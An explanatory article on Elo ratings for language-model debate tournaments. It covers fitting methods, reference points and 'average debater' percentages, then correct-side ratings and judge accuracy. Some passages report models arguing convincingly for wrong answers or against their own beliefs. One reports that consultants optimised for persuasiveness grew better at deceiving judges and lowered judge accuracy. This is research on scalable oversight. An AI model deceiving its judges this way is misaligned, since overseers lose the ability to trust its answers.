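Each pair of debaters in a tournament has a single win rate once both have argued each side. Four debaters produce six win rates and twenty produce 190, which is a lot to compare by eye. Elo ratings condense them into one number per debater.

### The formula

Written with two debaters' ratings, Ei and Ej, instead of the lead d, the formula for the chance of winning is

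P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Ej − Ei)/400))

Equal ratings give each debater a 50% chance. With a 400-point lead the power of ten is 0.1, so the chance is 1/1.1, or 90.9%. The inverse formula turns a win rate p into a rating gap:

Ei − Ej = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 60%, for example, means odds of 1.5 to 1 and a gap of 70 points.

| Rating gap | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
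|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 300 | 5.62 to 1 | 84.9% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |

Every 100 points of rating gap multiplies the stronger model's odds of winning by 1.78, but its chance of winning rises more and more slowly. Large gaps are therefore hard to measure. Raising the win rate from 50% to 51% adds 7 points to the gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 122.

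### The Bradley-Terry model on another scale

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model with different units. It comes from substituting π = 10^(E/400) for the strengths in πi / (πi + πj), so a debater with twice the strength of another is rated about 120 points higher. In the log-odds version of the model, one unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Elo points.

According to Fang and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, calling the strengths *Spielstärken* ("playing strengths"), and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) dates Arpad Elo's rating system for chess to 1961.

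We can derive the Elo model by assuming that each competitor's performance in a match equals its strength plus random noise, and that the better performance wins. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve, the chance of winning follows the Elo formula exactly. Some other rating systems assume normally distributed noise instead, which gives very similar chances of winning.

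### Updating after each debate, or fitting everything at once

In chess, ratings traditionally change as new games come in. Before a game, the formula gives player i's chance of winning, p. The result o is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the new rating is

new Ei = old Ei + K × (o − p)

The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. K scales the change. A player with a 90% chance of winning gains 0.1K for a win and loses 0.9K for a loss.

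Tang, Wang and Jin describe the Elo update as a form of online gradient descent. Each game moves the two players' ratings a small step in the direction that would have made its result more likely. Recent games therefore influence the ratings more than old ones, which is useful when players improve or decline. Tang, Wang and Jin found such changes in records of real games.

A language model's weights don't change during a tournament, so its first debate is as informative as its last. Suppose two debaters start with equal ratings, K is 32, and one of them wins the first ten debates and loses the next ten. It ends up 130 points behind, but it would end up 130 points ahead if it lost the first ten and won the next ten. Its record is 10–10 in both cases, so the best estimate of the rating gap is zero.

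Researchers who rate debaters therefore usually fit all the results at once. They use a computer to search for the ratings that minimize the total disagreement between the predicted and observed win rates. The order of the debates then doesn't affect the ratings.

### An example with four debaters

In this illustration, debaters A, B, C and D have ratings of 150, 50, −50 and −150. Their ratings differ by 100, 200 or 300 points, so the formula gives the following chances that the row debater beats the column debater. The last column adds up each row, giving the expected number of wins from one debate against each opponent.

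| | A | B | C | D | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 64.0% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 2.25 |
| B | 36.0% | – | 64.0% | 76.0% | 1.76 |
| C | 24.0% | 36.0% | – | 64.0% | 1.24 |
| D | 15.1% | 24.0% | 36.0% | – | 0.75 |

Now suppose we observe these win rates but don't know the ratings. The inverse formula turns A's three win rates into leads of 100, 200 and 300 points. A's rating is the average of these three leads and a zero for A's lead over itself, which is 150. B's leads are −100, 0, 100 and 200, so its rating is 50. The same calculation gives −50 for C and −150 for D.

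This shortcut works perfectly here because the six win rates agree with one another. Real win rates contain noise, and a win rate of 100% would mean an infinite lead, so researchers use a search instead. A simple version starts with every debater at zero, which predicts 1.5 wins for each. A actually has 2.25, so its rating should go up. If each rating moves by 100 points for every win by which the prediction falls short or overshoots, the search proceeds like this:

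| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 75 | 26 | −26 | −75 |
| 2 | 108 | 37 | −37 | −108 |
| 3 | 126 | 43 | −43 | −126 |
| 4 | 135 | 46 | −46 | −135 |
| Eventually | 150 | 50 | −50 | −150 |

The steps get smaller as the predicted wins approach the actual ones, and the search stops when they match. Each step resembles an Elo update in chess, except that it uses results from the whole tournament instead of one game.

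In practice, researchers use faster search methods. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. used BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the error to choose better steps. Reedi et al. compared BFGS with Adam, a method common in training neural networks, and chose Adam because it found the same ratings with less computation.

### How the fits differ

If some set of ratings matches every win rate exactly, any sensible measure of error leads to those ratings. Usually no set of ratings does, because there are more win rates than independent rating gaps. Four debaters have six win rates and three gaps, and twenty debaters have up to 190 win rates and 19 gaps. The measure of error then determines which mismatches count most.

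**Squared error.** Khan and colleagues take the difference between the predicted and the observed win rate for each pairing, square it, and add up the squares:

error = Σ (predicted win rate − observed win rate)²

Under squared error, predicting a 55% win rate when the actual rate is 50% adds the same penalty as predicting 94% when it is 99%. The second miss is much larger in rating points, so squared error penalizes wrong rating gaps relatively lightly when the debaters are very unequal.

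**Negative log-likelihood.** In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues instead minimised

error = −Σ observed win rate × log(predicted win rate)

where the sum includes each pairing from both debaters' points of view. This measures how improbable the observed results would be if the ratings were right. Predicting 94% instead of 99% now costs between six and seven times as much as predicting 55% instead of 50%.

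They switched from squared error to likelihood because it worked better with small numbers of games. They had sampled 512 debates among five debaters, or about 51 for each of the ten pairings if the debates were evenly spread. Likelihood probably worked better because luck moves a win rate more when the true chance of winning is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. A five-point gap between the predicted and observed win rates may easily be luck in an even pairing, but it is stronger evidence that the ratings are wrong in a lopsided one. Likelihood therefore penalizes the gap more in the lopsided pairing, while squared error penalizes it equally in both.

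The formula uses win rates rather than win counts, so a pairing with 60 debates counts the same as one with 40. A full likelihood would weight each pairing by its number of debates.

The two measures can give noticeably different ratings. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. No set of ratings fits all three win rates, because the first two imply that A should beat C only about 84% of the time. Maximum likelihood puts A 382 points above C and predicts win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%. Minimizing squared error puts A 353 points above C and predicts 73%, 73% and 88%. Maximum likelihood fits the lopsided result better than squared error does, but fits the two more even results worse.

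**Squared error on each question.** Carro and colleagues also used squared error, but compared the prediction with the score on each individual question, counting a split as 0.5. This sounds like a different method, but for a pairing with n questions,

Σ (score − prediction)² = n × (average score − prediction)² + a term that doesn't depend on the ratings

Every pairing used the same 145 questions, so using the average win rates would give the same best-fitting ratings. If some pairings had had more questions, they would have counted for more.

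In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of +110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had +12.9, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were below zero. In the sequential debates, o3 beat Gemini 76% of the time, but their ratings of +107.6 and −53.8 imply only about 72%, because each rating is a compromise fitted to a model's results against all its opponents.

Counting a tie as half a win can be questionable in chess, where a draw is a separate outcome. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability, and Fang and colleagues list versions by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. These extensions are mostly unnecessary for debates, because a split question counts as one win for each debater.

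**Judge probabilities.** Reedi and colleagues replaced wins with the probabilities that the judge model assigned to the two answers. Each match had four versions, so that each debater argued for both the correct and the incorrect answer, once speaking first and once speaking second. They recorded the logarithm of the judge's probability for each debater in every version, and the debater with the higher total won the match. They then weighted the outcomes by these log-probabilities when fitting the ratings.

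This keeps information that a plain verdict discards, since 51% and 99% no longer count the same. But logarithms give great weight to debates in which the judge is almost certain. Suppose the judge gives a debater 70%, 70%, 70% and 1%. The debater wins three of the four verdicts and averages just under 53%. But its log-probabilities add up to −5.7 and its opponent's to −3.6, so it loses the match because of the 1% debate. The method therefore relies on the judge being right when it is very confident, and model judges are often overconfident.

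### A check against TrueSkill

Khan and colleagues checked whether their ratings depended on the Elo method by also calculating them with TrueSkill, a Bayesian system that tracks how uncertain each rating is and uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.998 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 0.997 with Claude 2.1, 0.989 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.991 for all three together, and the rankings didn't change. The team reported Elo because language-model researchers were more familiar with it.

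The close agreement is unsurprising because the two curves differ mainly in very lopsided pairings. If both give the higher-rated debater a 64% chance of winning at a 100-point gap, then at 400 points the normal curve gives 92.4% and the logistic curve gives 90.9%. The check suggests that the exact curve and fitting method had little effect on this tournament. It can't show whether a single number per debater is enough, because both systems rely on that assumption.

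### Why a rating needs a reference point

The formula depends only on the difference Ei − Ej, so adding 1,000 points to every debater's rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ratings of 150, 50, −50 and −150 for the four debaters in the example would fit any data exactly as well as ratings of 1,150, 1,050, 950 and 850, so researchers have to choose a zero point.

Khan and colleagues gave Claude 2.1, writing a single version of each argument, a rating of zero. Any other debater's rating therefore converts directly into its chance of beating that baseline. The other debaters included GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, each choosing the best of 16 arguments. Averaged over the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo's rating was 141, which means a 69% chance of beating the baseline, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's was −60, which means a 41% chance.

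The other common choice is to make the ratings add up to zero, as Carro and colleagues' do, so that zero is the average of the pool. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to do this because it minimizes the statistical error in the ratings. With a reference debater, luck in that debater's matches shifts all the other ratings up or down together. The gaps between the others' ratings are the same under both choices.

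Percentage changes in Elo ratings are not meaningful because the zero point is arbitrary. Reedi and colleagues started all ratings at 400. They report that their evolved debating instructions averaged 544.23, compared with 412.38 for instructions generated without evolution, and call this a gain of 31.97%. The same improvement would have been 13% if ratings had started at 1,000, and more than 1,000% if they had started at zero. The meaningful figure is the 132-point difference, which corresponds to a 68% chance of winning.

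For the same reason, ratings from two separate tournaments aren't directly comparable. A debater rated 100 in a weak pool may be worse than one rated −50 in a strong pool. Including the same reference debater in both tournaments makes the comparison possible, provided that the judge and the questions are also the same.

### Debaters who never lose

If a debater wins every debate, no finite rating fits its results best. Suppose A beats B in all 20 of their debates. A 400-point lead would give A about a 15% chance of winning all 20, an 800-point lead 82%, and a 1,200-point lead 98%. Every increase in the lead makes the observed result more likely, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of A's rating is infinite. For a debater that always loses, the estimate is negative infinity.

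Minimizing squared error doesn't help, because the predicted win rate keeps getting closer to 100% as the rating lead grows. The program may still return a finite number, but that number depends on when the search stopped.

The gap between two groups of debaters can also have no finite estimate, as when A and B sometimes beat each other but never lose to C or D. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite ratings exist only if, for every way of dividing the debaters into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other.

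The usual remedy is a penalty on extreme ratings. In one common version, called a ridge penalty, the researcher subtracts

Σ Ei² / (2s²)

from the log-likelihood. Large ratings now have a cost, and at some point a further increase costs more than it gains. This is equivalent to assuming beforehand that ratings follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of s. It also settles the zero point, because the total penalty is smallest when the ratings average zero.

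In this illustration, the 20–0 record gives A a lead of 497 points when s is 200 points and 688 when s is 400. An unbeaten debater's rating depends heavily on the researcher's choice of s, so a report should state its value. The penalty matters less with more debates. With s at 200, a 200–0 record would give a lead of 819 points.

Another possibility is to leave the unbeaten competitors out. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark that rates 21 language models on how well they judge conversations. It treats each test item as an opponent, which a model beats by answering correctly. Of the 821 items, it removes the 118 on which all the models had the same result, since these don't help determine which model is better. That makes sense for test items, but in a debate tournament the unbeaten debater is probably the one researchers most want to rate.

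### What ratings add to a count of wins

In a complete round-robin with equally many debates per pairing, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the debaters in exactly the same order as their total wins. The reason is the stopping rule from the four-debater example. A maximum-likelihood fit ends when each debater's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

actual wins of i = Σ (debates against j) × P(i beats j)

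If A's rating is higher than B's, A has a better predicted chance than B against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against B. A's predicted total of wins must then be higher than B's, and so must its actual total. Cao and Zhao's ranking of eleven models by wins is therefore also the models' Bradley-Terry ranking. Tang, Liu and colleagues note the same agreement between totals and ratings when every model faces every item.

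Squared error doesn't guarantee this. Suppose X and Y each win half of their debates against each other. Against a similar debater M, X wins 50% and Y wins 55%. Against a much weaker debater D, which loses to M 95% of the time, X wins 99% and Y wins 93%. With 100 debates per pairing, X has 199 wins and Y has 198, so maximum likelihood ranks X first. Squared error ranks Y first because results against a far weaker opponent have little influence on the fit.

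Many different sets of win probabilities could produce the same total wins. Fang and colleagues also mention that the Bradley-Terry model gives the set with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond those totals.

If win rates and Elo ratings give the same order, a researcher who only wants to know which model came first can count wins. Ratings can also predict the result of a particular pairing, including one that never took place. They still work when the schedule is incomplete. Tang, Liu and colleagues tested this by recalculating their ratings from random samples of the results. With 10% of the data, the rank correlation with the full ranking was above 0.95.

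Rating gaps also depend less on who else is in the pool than win-rate gaps do. Suppose a fifth debater, 300 points weaker than D, joins the four in the example. D's overall win rate rises from 25% to 40% because it usually beats the newcomer, while A's rises only from 75% to 80%. The difference between their win rates shrinks from 50 to about 40 percentage points, although neither debater has changed. Their ratings remain 300 points apart, and A still has an 84.9% chance of beating D.

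## The implied probability of beating an average debater

A rating such as +123 means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale, so Arnesen and colleagues end by converting each rating into an implied probability of beating an average debater. This percentage is easy to understand, but readers can easily misinterpret it because it depends on which other models are in the pool and what the researchers count as a win, and because the phrase "average debater" is ambiguous.

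### Three meanings of "average debater"

The simplest approach is to apply the Elo formula once, against an imaginary opponent whose rating is the mean of the pool. In the earlier example with four debaters, the mean is zero, so debater A leads this opponent by 150 points and would beat it 70.3% of the time.

A researcher could instead apply the formula to each actual opponent and average the results. A's chances of beating B, C and D are 64.0%, 76.0% and 84.9%, which average 75.0%. This average is A's chance of beating an opponent picked at random from the three.

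The random opponent could also come from the whole pool, including A. A would beat a copy of itself half the time, so its average win probability would be the mean of 64.0%, 76.0%, 84.9% and 50%, which is 68.7%.

| Debater | Rating | Against a mean-rated opponent | Average over the other three | Average over the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| B | 50 | 57.1% | 58.7% | 56.5% |
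| C | −50 | 42.9% | 41.3% | 43.5% |
| D | −150 | 29.7% | 25.0% | 31.3% |

All three versions put the debaters in the same order, but A's percentage varies by more than six points. Leaving out the copy raises the best debater's percentage, because none of the remaining opponents is as good, and lowers the worst debater's. The effect shrinks as the pool grows. A debater that averages 75% against the others would average 68.7% over a pool of four that includes its copy, but 73.7% over a pool of 20 that does.

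The probability of beating a mean-rated opponent also differs from the average win probability across the pool because the Elo curve flattens out, so facing a very weak opponent adds little to a debater's chance of winning. Suppose a debater rated 150 has two opponents, one rated +400 and the other −400. Their mean rating is zero, and the debater would beat an opponent with that rating 70.3% of the time. But it would beat the strong opponent only 19.2% of the time and the weak one 96.0%, an average of 57.6%.

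Chess players make the same simplification when they calculate a tournament performance rating, which turns a player's score back into a rating. *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* (2023) explains that the standard calculation starts from the average rating of the player's opponents, which is misleading unless they are of similar strength.

### Which meaning fits the published figures

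Arnesen and colleagues never define the average debater, and their wording supports two readings. They write that the fully trained model wins 67% of the time "against the average debater in the sample", which suggests a single opponent with the mean rating. Elsewhere they write that the initial model, trained only to imitate transcripts, wins 31% "against other checkpoints", which sounds more like an average of its win rates against each of them. The exact formula should be in their published code.

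Arnesen and colleagues also report how the two models did against each other, which allows a partial check. If the percentages refer to a mean-rated opponent, the inverse Elo formula puts the model with 67% about 123 points above the mean and the one with 31% about 139 points below it. With that 262-point gap, the fully trained model should beat the initial one 81.9% of the time, and the reported figure is 82.5%.

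The same calculation works with odds and needs no ratings at all:

odds of X beating Y = (odds of X beating the average) / (odds of Y beating the average)

Here that is (67/33) / (31/69), or about 4.5 to 1. The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so they are consistent with any prediction between 81.2% and 82.6%, a range that includes the 82.5%.

Other meanings of "average" can also come close to the head-to-head result. Suppose the pool had five checkpoints and the three intermediate ones were equally good. If 67% and 31% were averages over the other four checkpoints, the fully trained model should beat the initial one about 77% of the time, which is clearly further from the head-to-head result. If they were averages over the whole pool, it should win about 83% of the time, which is as close to that result as 81.9% is. These predictions would change with more checkpoints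 or a wider spread among the intermediate ones. Even the right formula may not reproduce the head-to-head result exactly, because the ratings are a compromise between all the pairings.

There is another reason to doubt that the researchers averaged the win probabilities over the other checkpoints. In a complete round-robin fitted by maximum likelihood, that average would equal the observed win rate, which they could have counted without Elo ratings. With a squared-error fit, the two could differ slightly. "Average debater" therefore most likely means an opponent with the mean rating, but the published numbers don't prove it.

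### How the pool changes the percentage

Whichever meaning the researchers choose, adding or removing other debaters can change a model's percentage even if the model stays the same. Suppose two weak debaters, both rated −350, join the four in the example. The mean rating falls from zero to about −117. A's lead over the mean grows from 150 to 267 points, and its chance of beating a mean-rated opponent rises from 70.3% to 82.3%. The chance for D, the worst of the original four, rises from 29.7% to 45.2%. Adding two strong debaters instead would lower both percentages.

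| Pool | A against a mean-rated opponent | A's average over the others | A's average over the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 70.3% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| With two debaters at −350 | 82.3% | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| With two debaters at +350 | 54.8% | 54.6% | 53.8% |

A still beats B 64.0% of the time in all three pools.

The debaters in Arnesen and colleagues' tournament were checkpoints from a single training run, so the average debater represents a typical stage of that run. A figure of 67% for the last checkpoint means that training made the model better than it typically was along the way. It doesn't show that the model debates well by any outside standard, because a run that started with a terrible debater and ended with a poor one could produce the same figure.

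The implied probability also depends on when the researchers save checkpoints. In the five-checkpoint illustration, the initial model is rated −139, the final one +123 and the three in between about +5. If the researchers had saved five more checkpoints late in training, all rated +100, the mean would rise by 50 points. The final model's probability would drop from 67% to 60% and the initial model's from 31% to 25%, although the training run would be the same and the final model would still beat the initial one 81.9% of the time.

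Arnesen and colleagues use these win rates to study whether judges become more accurate as debaters improve. A different pool would change the models' win rates but not their order, so an upward trend would remain upward, but the gain in accuracy per point of win rate would change. Plotting accuracy against the Elo ratings avoids this because a new average shifts every rating by the same amount.

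The study also reports a different kind of win rate, for models trained for consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. A consultant wins whenever the judge gives its answer more than 50%. The consultants' win rate rose from 36% before this training to 50% after it (52% in the paper's discussion section). This gain isn't on the same scale as the debaters' rise from 31% to 67%, because the consultants' figure is the percentage of the judge's decisions in their favor, while the debaters' figure depends on which checkpoints were in the tournament. The two gains therefore don't show that training helped debaters more than twice as much as consultants.

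### Comparing percentages between studies

These probabilities are even less comparable between papers. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of +110.7 in a pool of four whose ratings add up to zero, which gives it a 65.4% chance of beating a mean-rated opponent. The fully trained checkpoint in Arnesen and colleagues' study, a modified Llama 3 8B, has 67%, but it is not a better debater than o3. Its opponents were earlier versions of itself, while o3's were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judges, questions and scoring rules also differed.

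Many leaderboards add 1,500 to every rating to avoid negative numbers. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of rating methods for language models, calls this the standard Elo scale. Converting such a rating into a chance of beating an average debater requires first subtracting the leaderboard's mean. If the mean is 1,500, a model rated 1,650 has a 70.3% chance, the same as debater A. On this scale, the two models in Arnesen and colleagues' study would be rated about 1,623 and 1,361.

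The mean of the published ratings isn't always exactly 1,500, for instance if a leaderboard hides old models without recalculating the rest. If the listed models average 1,520, the model at 1,650 leads the average by only 130 points, and its chance of beating an average debater is 67.9%. Using the actual mean avoids the error of assuming 1,500.

Ratings from two leaderboards aren't necessarily comparable, even if they use the same scale. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play strategy board games, sets the average rating to 1,500 separately within each group of models it compares, so the same rating can reflect different levels of skill in different groups.

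### What counts as a win

Arnesen and colleagues count wins by side-swapped pair, so 67% is the chance of winning a pair, not a single debate. Their wording can obscure this, because they write that the initial model wins 31% "of rounds", although they describe a round as one of the two debates and a win as depending on both.

The difference can be large. In one case from the earlier illustration, a debater won 68.7% of side-swapped pairs but only 54.9% of single debates. So the published percentage isn't enough to tell whether a model with a 67% win rate would win 55% of its debates or a good deal more.

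The wins were also decided by one judge, a specially trained GPT-4-Turbo, on one kind of question, a test set of 433 from the harder part of QuALITY. Arnesen and colleagues also tried an untrained GPT-4o as the judge, and the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. That is good evidence that the checkpoints' relative standing doesn't depend on the trained judge's quirks. But a correlation doesn't measure how spread out the win rates are. If one judge gave three checkpoints win rates of 30%, 50% and 70% and another gave them 45%, 50% and 55%, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the differences between the models would be much smaller under the second judge.

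Stated in full, the result is that, given the ratings, the fully trained checkpoint has an estimated 67% chance of getting the higher average confidence from this judge over two side-swapped debates on a hard QuALITY question, against a hypothetical opponent as good as the average checkpoint. That is too long for an abstract, but a shorter version should at least name the pool of checkpoints and say that the unit is a pair of debates.

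### Other ways to report the results

The most direct alternative is the average win rate, which is the share of contests a model actually won, calculated without a rating formula. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* reports a similar figure next to its ratings: the fraction of opponents that a model outranks, with half credit for ties. The win rate is reliable in a complete round-robin, but it depends on the pool of opponents just as much as the implied probability does.

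Researchers can remove that dependence by reporting each model's chance of beating a named reference opponent, such as Khan and colleagues' Claude 2.1 baseline. But as models improve, they eventually all beat a single reference. A model that leads the reference by 600 points wins 96.9% of the time and one that leads by 800 wins 99.0%, so a substantial difference in skill changes the win rate by only about two percentage points.

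The choice of reference opponent can decide which of two models looks better. Before their main training run, Arnesen and colleagues tried several ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. One version of the model learned from the logarithm of the confidence and another from its log-odds. Against the initial imitation-only model, the logarithm version won 79% of debates and the log-odds version 76%. Against a model trained only on which speech was better, without the confidence, the logarithm version won 67% and the log-odds version 71%. Both lost to a version that used the confidence directly, winning 41% and 42%. Differences of three or four points may well be luck, but a researcher who had used only one of these opponents as the reference would have reported what looked like a clear order.

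A fixed panel of opponents is less sensitive to such accidents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) uses one to rate successive versions of game-playing agents. The opponents come from archived human competitions and have fixed ratings, so the researchers estimate only the newcomer's rating. To keep that rating finite for an agent that wins or loses every match, they add one imaginary draw against an opponent with the panel's mean rating. With this draw, an agent that won 20 out of 20 matches against mean-rated opponents would be rated 645 points above the mean, and one that won 100 out of 100 such matches would be rated 921 points above it.

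*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* includes two warnings that would also apply to debate. An agent can finish with the highest rating against the panel without ever beating the panel's leader directly. And if developers use results against the panel to improve the agent, those results no longer show how it would do against new opponents. For example, a debater tuned against five fixed opponents may have learned only what works against those five.

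Printing the full matrix of win rates, with one entry for each pairing, is the most informative option. The entry for A against B stays the same whoever else joins the tournament, and readers can use the matrix to calculate any of the summaries, including all three versions of the "average debater" percentage. Arnesen and colleagues show such a matrix beside the overall win rates.

A matrix of win rates becomes harder to read as the pool grows, and some of the win rates will look impressive by luck. If all 190 pairings of 20 debaters were even, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still flag nine or ten as uneven on average. Carro and colleagues had only six pairings and still adjusted for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. For a large pool, the ratings belong in the main text and the matrix in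 an appendix, along with the mean rating and the number of debates behind each entry.

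## Separate ratings for each side, and what they say about truth

Two models can have the same overall rating even if one wins mainly when it defends the correct answer and the other wins almost as often with the wrong answer as with the correct one. On questions with known answers, researchers can measure this difference by giving each model two ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong one.

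### One model, two players

Khan and colleagues treat each model as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the incorrect one. If debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, the chance that debater 1 wins is

P(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2^I − E1^C)/400))

Here E1^C is debater 1's correct-side rating and E2^I is debater 2's incorrect-side rating. This is the ordinary Elo formula, but the fit now uses a separate win rate for each way of assigning the sides. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters as ten players in the same way. (Their formula divides by 500 instead of 400, so 100 of their points equal 80 of the usual ones.)

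The difference between a model's two ratings is its correct-side advantage. In self-play, a model's correct-side player meets its own incorrect-side player, so the advantage also predicts judge accuracy:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E^C − E^I)/400))

In the example below, models X and Y have the same average rating but differ in their ratings for each side. Their opponent, Z, is rated +100 on the correct side and −100 on the incorrect side.

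| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-side rating | +50 | +200 |
| Incorrect-side rating | −50 | −200 |
| Average rating | 0 | 0 |
| Wins against Z with the correct answer | 70.3% | 84.9% |
| Wins against Z with the incorrect answer | 29.7% | 15.1% |
| Average win rate against Z | 50% | 50% |
| Judge accuracy in self-play | 64.0% | 90.9% |

A tournament that averages over sides would rank X and Y as equals, but a judge would learn far more from a debate between two copies of Y than from one between two copies of X. Debates between X and Y wouldn't reveal this difference, because whichever model had the correct answer would win 80.8% of the time. Debates between two models determine only the sum of their correct-side advantages, so researchers need a third model or some self-play to find each model's advantage.

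The separate ratings also require an answer key, so only the overall rating is available for questions without one. It therefore matters in practice whether a high overall rating usually comes with a large correct-side advantage.

### How much the correct answer helps

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, models had higher ratings when defending the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for models with higher overall ratings. The result held with different model judges. This supports the assumption behind debate that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about a story hidden from the judge.

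This is probably partly because the story contains more good evidence for the correct answer. When Khan and colleagues let debaters submit only quotations, judges were considerably more accurate than when they saw both quotations and arguments, so the arguments were helping the wrong side. Stronger debaters also used longer quotations and more quotations that matched the text, while weaker debaters more often made them up. If debating skill in this setting largely means finding the right passage, it makes sense that skill helps the side with better passages more.

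Kenton and colleagues also found a correct-side advantage for all five of their debaters, but it didn't clearly grow with overall rating. It seemed to grow slightly on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, with less of a trend on text-only tasks where the judge saw everything.

The correct side still often had an advantage on those open tasks, but the debaters may have had little to do with it. A judge who would pick the right answer 85% of the time without help gives the correct side a head start of about 300 points. Khan and colleagues' model judges could only guess without the story, so the correct side had no head start, and the judges' 76% accuracy after a debate corresponds to an advantage of 200 points. The correct side's advantage is therefore informative only alongside the judge's unaided accuracy.

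The correct side's advantage can shrink during a debate. Carro and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each other before several judges. With GPT-5.2 as judge, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, which would mean that the correct side's advantage grew from about 300 to 390 points. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which would mean that the advantage shrank from about 305 to 230 points. The fall could be chance (p = 0.068), but split ratings still describe how a debater performs in front of a particular judge.

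### Ratings by belief

Questions of opinion have no correct side, so in their 2025 study Carro and colleagues split the ratings by what each model believed. Before the debates, they asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then rated each model as two players, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it.

In the simultaneous debates, all four models, from top-rated o3 to bottom-rated Gemini 2.0 Flash, had higher ratings when defending their beliefs than when arguing against them.

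The sequential debates show how much an overall rating can hide. There, o3 led Claude Sonnet 4 by 102 points overall, but the two were almost equal when each defended its own belief. Claude fell behind because it did much worse when arguing against its belief. GPT-4o was clearly better than Gemini when both defended their beliefs, yet finished slightly below it overall. The difference between the two ratings was fairly small for both o3 and Gemini, so it didn't simply grow with skill as the correct-side advantage had in Khan and colleagues' tournament. (Some of these differences may come from the uneven assignment of sides in the sequential debates.)

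Carro and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard, since a model that argues against its belief is, in a sense, lying. But the judge's opinions could also explain the ratings. The judge usually favoured the same position on a question whoever defended it. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's opinions, for example that a personal trainer shouldn't invent certifications, then defending a belief usually meant defending the easier side. A model would then get a higher rating when defending its beliefs even if conviction made no difference to how well it argued.

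A second test makes this explanation more plausible. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite positions, without telling it which position the model believed. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. But if the better arguments were losing, the verdicts may have depended more on what the judge already thought. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how well two models defend the same answer to questions on which they disagree.

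### Do better debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues introduced debater ratings mainly to study this question. They had each debater from their tournament debate a copy of itself on 400 new questions, then compared the judge's accuracy with the debater's overall rating. The two were strongly correlated, and accuracy rose with rating for all three model judges. This evidence partly overlaps with the growing correct-side advantage, because judge accuracy in self-play measures nearly the same thing, but it shows that the pattern also holds on questions that weren't used to calculate the ratings.

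The result depends on having an opponent. When Khan and colleagues optimised consultants (models that argue alone) for persuasiveness, judges became less accurate. The consultants improved more at defending incorrect answers than correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so optimisation had more room to improve their deception. Some of the decline is also built into the measure, since a consultant that always convinced the judge would produce an accuracy of 50%.

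The evidence from human judges is thinner. People were more accurate when judging GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141, than when judging Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated 79 and −60 in the versions tested. But they did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, despite the 139-point difference between them. Khan and colleagues think people and language models find different things persuasive, so ratings from model judges may not predict very well how a debater will affect human judges. (The question sets also differed between these experiments.)

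Arnesen and colleagues ran a stronger test by training a model to win. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one that had only learned to imitate transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). An earlier attempt to train debaters, which Ansh Radhakrishnan described in 2023, had produced no significant gain. Training consultants had no apparent effect on judge accuracy.

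It is less clear what caused the gain. The researchers found little sign that pointing out an opponent's errors affected the verdicts. Averaged over all checkpoints, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants' cases side by side, even though neither consultant had seen the other's arguments. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as the untrained one, so it may have helped the judge mostly by supplying more evidence.

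### Where the trend weakens

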